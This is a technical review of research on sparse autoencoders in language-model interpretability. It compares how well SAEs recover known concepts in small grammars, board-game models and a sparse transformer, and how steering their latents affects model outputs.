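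Joshi and colleagues' criticisms of the MCC apply less strongly here. They found that random noise could score 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples, because some latent will always correlate with a variable by chance. Mueller and colleagues avoid this by choosing latents on one set of sentences and scoring them on another. However, the MCC still penalises SAEs when several latents share a variable. In Joshi and colleagues' tests, it fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as this sharing increased, although no information was lost. Part of the gap between probes and SAEs may therefore come from SAEs splitting variables across latents.

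*Who Guards the Guardians?* shares three co-authors with Mueller's earlier study, so it is more a refinement of that study's methods than an outside reply.

### Concepts that occur together

In ordinary text, concepts are rarely independent. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of foot length and body height. We can imagine changing one without the other, but tall people tend to have long feet, so a learning system may represent both as a single "size" variable.

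For the autoencoders they studied, the problem is worse than the one in Locatello and colleagues' theorem. There, the true variables and a mixed version of them fit the data equally well. Now suppose that foot length f and height h follow bell curves with a variance of 1 and have a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference are uncorrelated, because

cov(f + h, f − h) = var(f) − var(h) = 0

An autoencoder whose latents must be independent can therefore use "overall size" and "feet relative to height", but not foot length and height themselves. Träuble and colleagues prove more generally that if the true variables are correlated and the model assumes independent latents, only a mixed representation can fit the data perfectly.

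They then trained 4,260 image models. In one data set, they made an object's size correlate with the viewing angle and measured how difficult the two were to separate. The entanglement score was 0.08 without correlation, 0.13 with a weak correlation and 0.38 with the strongest. For pairs of uncorrelated variables, it stayed at about 0.09. Correcting the latents after training with 100 labelled images lowered the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and training on pairs of images that differed in one variable often separated the variables perfectly.

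The proof does not cover SAEs, which don't assume independent latents, but sparsity can also favour merging concepts that occur together. To test this, Mueller and colleagues selected training sentences to set the correlation between science and positive sentiment at values from 0 to 1. The language models were already trained and did not change. In the test sentences the two concepts were uncorrelated, so a latent that had merged them would score lower.

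The more strongly two concepts are correlated, the fewer sentences there are to tell them apart, because fewer have one concept without the other. If two concepts, such as past tense and passive voice, each apply to half the sentences and have correlation r, then (1 − r)/2 of the sentences have exactly one of them. This is 25% at r = 0.5, 5% at 0.9 and none at 1.

The MCCs of probes and SpaDE stayed fairly constant up to a correlation of 0.5 and then declined. Most other methods also got worse above 0.5. SSAEs continued to perform well until the correlation reached 1, where no method can separate the concepts without further assumptions. When the researchers instead made past tense correlate with passive voice, the probes dropped sharply from 0.9.

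It makes sense that even probes suffer, because if most positive sentences are about science, a probe can learn to use positive wording as a clue to the science label. SSAEs may do better because they learn from changes between sentences, somewhat like the image models trained on pairs. But the comparison is not entirely even, since the researchers trained SSAEs on the last layer and the other SAEs on a middle layer, choosing the layer where each type did better. Two of the study's authors also helped design the SSAE.

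### Measuring side effects

The high disentanglement scores suggest that steering a latent should change only its own concept. To test this, Mueller and colleagues set one latent to five times its maximum training activation and added the resulting change in the reconstruction to the original activation vector. Unlike Menon and colleagues' clamping, this keeps the parts of the vector that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

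An earlier version of Mueller and colleagues' paper chose the latent for each concept by multiplying each latent's activation by the gradient of a final-layer probe's score, which estimates how much the latent contributes to that score. Scores that ignore the output can differ greatly from a latent's steering effect. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports that the largest discovery coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the latents' steering effects and had the opposite sign in 21–50% of cases, depending on the set tested.

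The researchers measured the effects of steering with probes on the final layer. For a concept value i, they define

selectivity = |change in i| / sum of |changes in the values of other concepts|

independence = |change in i| / sum of |changes in i from steering other concepts' latents|

If steering the science latent changes the log-probability of science by 2 and the log-probabilities of other concepts' values by a total of 4, the latent's selectivity is 0.5. If steering the latents for other concepts changes the log-probability of science by a total of 1, the science latent's independence is 2. Neither score counts other values of the same concept, such as fantasy, because making a text more scientific should make it less like fantasy.

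The table gives the average scores from the earlier version for SAEs trained with a correlation of 0.1 or 0.9 between science and positive sentiment.

| SAE | Correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Top-k | 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
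| Top-k | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Steering increased the intended concept, unlike clamping single latents in Menon and colleagues' ordinary SAEs, but it also changed many unrelated concepts. A selectivity of 0.30 means the combined side effects were more than three times as large as the intended effect. Some latents were much more selective, with the best SSAE latent reaching 2.74.

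The averages understate how selective the steering is, because the denominator adds up many small effects. Each concept value is compared with seven to nine values from other concepts. If steering changed the intended value and all the others equally, the score would be only 0.11 to 0.14. With eight other values, a selectivity of 0.30 means that the average side effect is about 42% as large as the intended effect. The sum also counts a change in tense twice, since "past" goes up as "present" goes down. The side effects are substantial, but the intended effect is usually larger than a typical side effect.

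More correlation in the SAE's training data did not lower the scores, so this correlation can't be the main cause of the side effects. The revised version of the paper, which chooses latents by correlation, also finds widespread side effects. In that version, choosing latents by gradient instead of correlation produced larger effects overall but slightly lower selectivity.

### Side effects that add up

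Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once and compared the result with the sum of their separate effects. They call the latents disjoint if the two agree. In this invented example, the latents are disjoint but not selective:

| Latent steered | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science | +3 | +1 |
| Positive sentiment | +0.5 | +2 |
| Both | +3.5 | +3 |

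In the experiments, the sum closely predicted the combined effect. R², the share of variation it explained, was between 0.93 and 1.00 for every SAE compared, even at a correlation of 0.9.

A simple linear model can explain why latents have several effects but hardly interact. Steering a latent adds a vector v to the residual stream. If later layers left v unchanged, the score of a probe with weights w would change by w · v, so the latent would affect every concept whose probe direction is not perpendicular to v. Steering with two vectors would change the score by w · v₁ + w · v₂, the sum of their separate effects. Real layers do transform the vector, but the results suggest that the overall response is close to linear.

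So additivity also doesn't show that two latents use separate parts of the activation space. In a linear model, the effects of two latents would add up even if they had the same dictionary entry. The earlier version of the paper describes disjoint latents as occupying non-overlapping subspaces. The revised version defines disjointness as a lack of interaction, which is closer to what the experiment measures.

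*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) also challenges the idea that a latent controls a single output. It reports that interventions on facts can change several output directions even when their effect is clear and structured, so steering along one direction may also alter related probabilities.

### Where the side effects come from

Mueller and colleagues attribute the side effects mainly to the SAEs, because each final-layer probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. But a probe can pass this check and still be sensitive to another concept. Suppose a tense probe computes 10t + s, where t is 1 for past and −1 for present, and s is 1 for positive and −1 for negative sentiment. The sign of the score always matches t, so the probe is perfect on tense and at chance on sentiment. Steering that raises s by 5 would also raise the tense score by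 5. Setting latents to five times their normal maximum makes this kind of error more likely.

The examples of generated text are some evidence that doesn't depend on probes. With a science latent active, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a girl who had a rare genetic disorder. Steering with SAEs trained at a correlation of 1 tended to change several concepts in the text, but a few examples can't show how common such changes are.

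Some side effects may also come from the language model rather than the SAE. The grammar makes voice independent of domain, but scientific writing in the models' original training data may have used the passive more often than news did. Steering Gemma towards science could then make passive sentences more likely even if the latent represented science perfectly. One could test this by steering along a direction learned from the labels. If that direction had similar side effects, the SAE would not be the main cause.

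Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that their sentences are much less varied than the text researchers normally use to train SAEs, and that they studied only four concepts, all categorical. They also suggest some concepts may need more than one dimension. "Science" covers many subjects, so steering it with a single latent may be too crude, even if that latent accurately represents one of those subjects.

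## Where small grammars fall short of natural language

Menon and colleagues' models learned only from grammars, unlike the models that Mueller and colleagues tested. These grammars leave out many features of natural language, and each omission weakens a different conclusion about SAEs.

### Room for every word

Researchers built SAEs to undo superposition, but a model of the English grammar has little need for it. Its 128 dimensions can give each of the 60 word tokens a perpendicular direction and leave 68 dimensions for position and context. Expr and Dyck-2 have even fewer tokens. But Pythia-70M, a small model of ordinary text examined in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026), has 50,304 tokens and 512 dimensions, or about 98 tokens per dimension. Menon and colleagues do not discuss this difference, which is inferred from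 the models' sizes. A network with room for perpendicular directions may still learn overlapping ones.

If the inference is right, it weakens the positive results most. A latent for adjectives shows that an SAE can find a category when the model has more than enough dimensions, but separating one concept from thousands that share the same dimensions is much harder.

Negative results, such as the adjective latent's lack of effect, may also be partly a product of the small language. Most of the matched latents came from SAEs with 1,024 latents, far more than this language seems to need, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has concepts. When an SAE has so many spare latents, and up to 128 are active at once, several can carry the same information, and clamping one of them then changes little.

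Allowing too many latents to be active at once can also sharply reduce the share of true directions an SAE recovers. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues describe a synthetic test with 128 known directions. A top-k SAE recovered 98.4% of them at k = 20 but only 23.4% at k = 50.

### What ordinary English adds

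In the English grammar, every word has one part of speech. In ordinary English, "houses" is a verb in "the city houses ten thousand people" and a noun in "the city houses are small". Solinsky and Pakhomov had to leave such words out of their measure of verb choice, so they kept only words that an automatic parser labelled as verbs in more than 75% of cases. Because the English grammar has no such words, the matches on parts of speech support only the weaker claim that an SAE can find a list of interchangeable tokens.

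The English grammar also lacks agreement. In "the keys to the cabinet are", the verb takes its number from a noun several words earlier, and attention has to carry that information forward. A model trained on the English grammar similarly needs information from earlier words to work out whether a noun is in the subject or an object, and whether a conjunction joins noun phrases or verb phrases, but not to recognise an adjective or adverb. Latents for adjectives and adverbs therefore provide little evidence about how an SAE handles relations between words.

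The sentences have no meaning either. The distribution of the token after a noun depends on the noun's position but not on which of the ten nouns it is, so the model can discard the noun's identity. A model of ordinary text has to keep it, because "dogs" and "theories" lead to different continuations. Its SAE has to separate grammar from meaning, and can fail to. One of Solinsky and Pakhomov's latents seemed to mark plural nouns for people, such as "children", rather than plural nouns in general. The correlation of 0.985 for adjectives is probably higher than we should expect for a grammatical category in real text.

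Finally, the grammar has no long tail of rare concepts. Even in Dyck-2, depths of 11 or more aren't rare, since the average depth is 8.3. In synthetic tests with unequal frequencies, SAEs mostly missed the rare directions but still explained about as much variance as before. An SAE could therefore find every category in a small grammar and still miss most of what a large model represents.

### One site and a short list

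Menon and colleagues clamped latents at a point where only one block remained before the output. Their result doesn't show whether latents in the early layers of a deep model have more or less influence, or whether an SAE that reads the output of an attention component, as some of Solinsky and Pakhomov's do, would find more useful latents.

A small grammar has a short list of variables, so researchers know in advance which latents to look for. Finding a latent for adjectives, for example, confirms that an SAE can recover a variable they expected. But researchers want SAEs mainly for cases where they don't know what a model represents, and these tests don't show how often someone who starts without a list will give a latent a plausible but wrong label.

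Menon and colleagues acknowledge that moving to natural data could cause significant complications. They cite Lachapelle and colleagues (2023), who showed that interpretable latents are much harder to identify in the full range of natural text than in data from a single task. Menon and colleagues suggest that the grammars avoid this problem because a whole grammar varies about as much as the text of one natural-language task. If so, their SAEs are most comparable to SAEs trained on a narrow range of text rather than on the whole web.

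They still expect the essence of their results to carry over. They cite as early support the 2024 test by Chaudhary and Geiger, in which SAE latents were no better than individual neurons at separating facts in GPT-2 small. In their conclusion, they predict only that latents will not *always* be causally relevant, which is almost certain to be true of any large dictionary. In their introduction, they make the much stronger claim that latents *rarely* affect the output, and several studies from 2026 bear on that claim.

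### Latents for single words

The broadest of these tests uses latents that respond to one word and its variants, so their labels are in little doubt. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose latents whose dictionary entries were closer to one token's embedding than to any other's by an unusually wide margin, although the cosine similarity only had to exceed 0.2. Wherever such a latent was active, they subtracted its contribution from the activation vector and left the rest unchanged, including the part the SAE fails to reconstruct. They then measured how much the model's score for that token fell, compared with removing random latents of similar strength.

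The scores fell significantly more than in the control in 178 of 208 layers. Cho and colleagues also ranked all tokens by applying the model's output matrix directly to the edited vector, and the table shows how often the token stayed near its original place in that ranking. GemmaScope and LlamaScope are public collections of SAEs.

| Model | SAEs | Layers with a significant effect | Tokens that kept their rank |
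|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | GemmaScope | 26 of 26 | 70.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | 68.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | GemmaScope | 42 of 42 | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-1B | GemmaScope | 9 of 26 | 90.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | 68.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LlamaScope | 31 of 32 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | LlamaScope | 28 of 32 | 95.5% |

This result follows partly from the selection method. If a model uses the same vector to represent a token as input and to score it as output, subtracting an entry partly aligned with that vector directly lowers the token's score. Cho and colleagues checked for this by comparing the latents with others whose entries were equally well aligned with an embedding. The effect remained significant in eight of the nine cases they tested.

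Many of the effects are small. Removing a latent for a number or digit lowered the score by 0.52 on average, but removing one for a content noun lowered it by only 0.06. Content nouns made up about half of the 26,594 latents, and only 13% of them changed the score by more than 0.1. A drop of 0.06 lowers the odds of the token by about 6% if nothing else changes, which would not be visible in a plot of generated sentences like the one Menon and colleagues used. The claim that a latent "rarely has an effect" is therefore wrong for this kind of latent, though it may well be true that the effect is rarely noticeable in the text.

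The effects also depend on the layer. In Gemma-2-2B with GemmaScope, the average drop was 0.02 in the first quarter of the layers and 0.26 in the last quarter, but early removals disrupted later layers more. A model with an SAE at only one position cannot show this pattern.

For Gemma-3-1B, 91% of tokens kept their rank with one set of SAEs and 68% with the other, so a weak effect can reflect the choice of SAE rather than how the model works. The LlamaScope figures are harder to interpret because Cho and colleagues used those SAEs on only two Llama-based models in their full-depth tests. They call the LlamaScope latents redundant, meaning that other latents make up for the loss. But a latent with a small effect would also leave the ranking unchanged, even if no other latent carried the same information.

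### Singular and plural

Tests of subject-verb agreement can be much closer to the part-of-speech experiments. Solinsky and Pakhomov gave Pythia-70M pairs of prompts such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". They looked for latents whose activations on the singular prompts did not overlap with those on the plural ones. They then replaced a latent's value on one prompt with its value on the other and measured how the model's preference between singular and plural verbs changed across 367 pairs such as "is" and "are".

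Some of these latents clearly control the output. Removing plural latents from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to a singular subject made it produce plural verbs. Intervening on the singular latents worked less well. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default, and they report similar results for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. A default value may not need its own latent, so looking for one latent per value, as in the grammar experiments, could count as a failure of the SAE even when it missed nothing.

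Their method makes effects easier to find than Menon and colleagues' clamping does. They changed a latent at one token instead of every token, used values that occur in real sentences, and measured probabilities instead of counting words in generated text. The two studies' results may therefore differ as much because of the tests as because of the languages.

Menon and colleagues' central observation does reappear, however. Pythia has more latents that mark plural nouns than latents that affect the verb.

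Solinsky and Pakhomov also found the reverse problem. Setting one latent to a high value on the last word of the prompt strongly promotes plural verbs, but the model does not normally use that latent for long-distance agreement in these sentences. In "the dogs that the woman sees", the latent follows the number of "woman", but the next verb has to agree with "dogs". Only the latent's ordinary activations revealed this, since the intervention had succeeded. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an edit to a model's activations changes the answer by switching on a route that is normally inactive. A clamping test on a grammar should therefore also check the latent's ordinary activations, even when clamping has the expected effect.

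### Reasoning

Grammatical number is a simple property with two values. Researchers have also claimed to find latents for reasoning, usually by looking for ones that are much more active on worked solutions than on other text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this method in 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text.

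They first took a few of the words each latent responds to most, such as "wait", and inserted them into text without any reasoning. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active. These figures include small increases and use each latent's strongest response across several ways of inserting the words. In the main experiments, 23% to 66% of the latents showed large increases.

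Ma and colleagues then gave a language model up to ten attempts to find counterexamples for latents that had passed. The model had to write text that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and paraphrase passages of reasoning so that the latent became nearly inactive. They examined 248 latents and judged none to be a genuine reasoning latent.

That test is demanding, and it would be more convincing if we knew that a correctly labelled latent could pass it. As a control, researchers could use a grammar to build a latent that follows bracket depth exactly, then see whether it passes the same test.

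Ma and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple model of sparsity. Suppose a passage of reasoning contains a recurring cue, such as "wait", with strength 1. Everything else that makes it reasoning also has a total length of 1, but is spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions, with 0.1 on each. With one dictionary entry per direction, an L1 penalty of λ = 0.4 lowers every latent by 0.2, or to zero if it was smaller. The cue's latent falls to 0.8, and the other 100 fall to zero.

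Parts of speech resemble the cue because there are few of them and they recur in the same form. An SAE should therefore do well on them, but this gives little reason to expect it to do well on a concept as varied as reasoning.

A small experiment shows that these latents can affect the model's output. Ma and colleagues steered Gemma-3-12B with each of the three top-ranked latents and tested it on competition mathematics (AIME) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

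| Test | Accuracy without steering | Steering latent 1053 | Steering latent 0 | Steering latent 578 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 13.6% | 20.2% | 33.3% |

The abstract describes these changes as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with a fall from 37.9% to 13.6%. The AIME percentages are consistent with a set of only 30 problems, so a drop to 20.0% could mean two fewer correct answers. GPQA questions have four options, and 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing, so steering probably disrupted the model's answers in some general way. These latents thus have the opposite weakness to Menon and colleagues' adjective latent, which had a well-supported label but no visible effect.

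### Concepts with subtypes

Natural concepts often contain narrower ones, and sparsity can leave gaps in the latent for the broader concept. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for female names and another for "Lily". Both should be active on the word "Lily". But if the dictionary entry for "Lily" also includes the direction for female names, the "Lily" latent can represent both concepts by itself. Training for sparsity then favours a general latent that responds to every female name except "Lily". Researchers call this feature absorption. In a related problem, feature splitting, the SAE learns latents for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

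The English grammar has a minimal version of this hierarchy, because each part of speech contains ten words. Absorption could occur there unnoticed. Suppose that the ten conjunctions are equally common and together make up a tenth of all tokens, and that a latent is active with constant strength on nine of them but never on the tenth. Its correlation with the category would be 0.94, slightly higher than the 0.932 that Menon and colleagues report for their conjunction latent. Scoring each word separately would reveal the missing conjunction.

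Cao and colleagues build the hierarchy into the SAE. Their Tree SAE arranges latents in levels, and a child latent can be active only when its parent is. Each level, together with those above it, must also reconstruct the activation vector, which encourages parents to capture the general part and children to add detail. Training periodically moves inactive children to other parents.

Cao and colleagues also show why activity alone is a poor guide to hierarchy. One latent for times, such as "today" and "morning", was always active when another latent responded to "Republican" and "Democrat". The usual criterion would count the political latent as a subtype of the time latent. But the time latent was only faintly active on those words, and its dictionary entry had little in common with the political concept. They therefore also require the dictionary entries of both parent and child to align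 with the direction of the child concept.

On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs produced substantially more pairs that met both conditions than Matryoshka or top-k SAEs did. Tree and Matryoshka SAEs were about equally good at avoiding absorption and splitting, and both did better than top-k SAEs. Tree SAEs also had the most inactive latents.

The comparison favours Tree SAEs somewhat, because Cao and colleagues designed them to meet these conditions. It also takes the reference direction for each child concept from a linear probe trained to predict when the child latent is active, so the probe will learn any wrong boundaries the latent has. A grammar with several levels of category, or SynthSAEBench with its built-in hierarchies, would provide parent and child concepts that don't depend on the SAE being tested.

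### Board games

Board-game models are more demanding than grammars in one important way, because many facts about a board are true at once. The opening position in chess satisfies 32 of the 768 properties on Karvonen and colleagues' list, one for each piece, whereas an English token has a single part of speech. The gap between SAEs and probes was large in the board-game models, which suggests that the matches on parts of speech were good partly because the task was simple.

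Researchers know less about chess games than about text generated from a probabilistic grammar. The rules of chess determine the exact position and which moves are legal, but not the probability of each move, whereas the grammar gives the correct probability of every next token. If people played the games, their moves also depended on plans and skill, which researchers have no list of. A latent that tracked an attack on the king would therefore look unexplained even if the model relied on it.

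Knowing the board position also doesn't settle how much an SAE has found. In 2024 Robert Huben reported that SAEs had found only 9 of 180 board-state features in an Othello model. Karvonen and colleagues' best Othello SAE had a coverage of 0.52 and a board reconstruction score of 0.95. The studies used different SAEs and criteria, so the numbers are not directly comparable, but they vary widely even though the true board state is known.

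### A language model with known units

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, object that neither board games nor hand-made tasks involve natural language. They trained a five-layer transformer on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4, and changed its MLPs so that only the 8 most active of each MLP's 8,192 neurons contribute at each token. Each of these neurons adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation, so researchers know which 8 vectors make up the MLP's output.

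This is the structure that an SAE is meant to find, and superposition is unavoidable here because 8,192 vectors share 256 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of the MLP in a middle layer, with the correct number of latents and the correct k. They also trained a transcoder, which has the same form as an SAE but predicts the MLP's output from its input rather than from the output itself. They matched each neuron's vector to the closest dictionary entry and averaged the cosine similarities.

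| Type | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 8 | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 0.378 | 0.661 |
| BatchTopK | 0.411 | 0.701 |

Random directions would score about 0.24 in a space of this size, so 0.465 is a poor result. Yet the SAE's normalised reconstruction error was only 0.038. The SAE therefore combined good reconstruction with poor recovery, as SAEs have on synthetic vectors, even though the network was trained on readable text and the conditions should have suited an SAE. This is probably the best evidence that the problem is not confined to artificial data.

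Korznikov and colleagues attribute the transcoder's advantage to its task. An SAE can reach a low error with directions that are convenient but unrelated to the computation, while a transcoder has to reproduce what the MLP does. But with k = 8, the transcoder has the same form as the MLP it imitates, so it could also succeed by copying the weights. It still does better than the SAE when changing k or using BatchTopK removes the exact match, but its form remains very similar to this MLP's. The transcoder may have less of an advantage in an ordinary transformer, where most neurons are active to some degree at every token.

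Causal effects also look different in the sparse model. After "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Korznikov and colleagues found 11 neurons that retain 95% of this probability when all the others are set to zero. One of them responds to hunger, and forcing it to a strongly negative value sharply lowered the probability of "eat". For 14 of 15 further prompts, 50 neurons or fewer were enough to retain 95% of the probability. Only 8 neurons are active per layer, which leaves little room for duplicates. This fits the suspicion that the loose limit in Menon and colleagues' SAEs hid the effects of single latents.

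The Sparse Transformer lacks the list of correct concepts that a grammar provides. Researchers know its vectors, which they don't for a model trained on a grammar, but they still have to work out what those vectors mean. Korznikov and colleagues labelled the neurons in the usual way, from the text that activates them, and had a language model test such descriptions on new examples. The average accuracy was 0.87, compared with 0.61 for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss and 0.5 for guessing. The known vectors also cover only the MLP outputs. Menon and colleagues' SAEs read the residual stream, which also contains token embeddings and attention outputs, for which the Sparse Transformer provides no reference.

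The stories also limit the range of concepts. Korznikov and colleagues say that the neurons respond to simple grammatical patterns, characters' states and storytelling conventions, and that a model of this size has little capacity for abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world.

They did move a step closer to ordinary models by training a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, which had 8,192. Each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons, while each original neuron was spread over only about 20 dense ones. This is superposition with a known source, so researchers could train an SAE on the dense activations and check how many of the original neurons it recovers.
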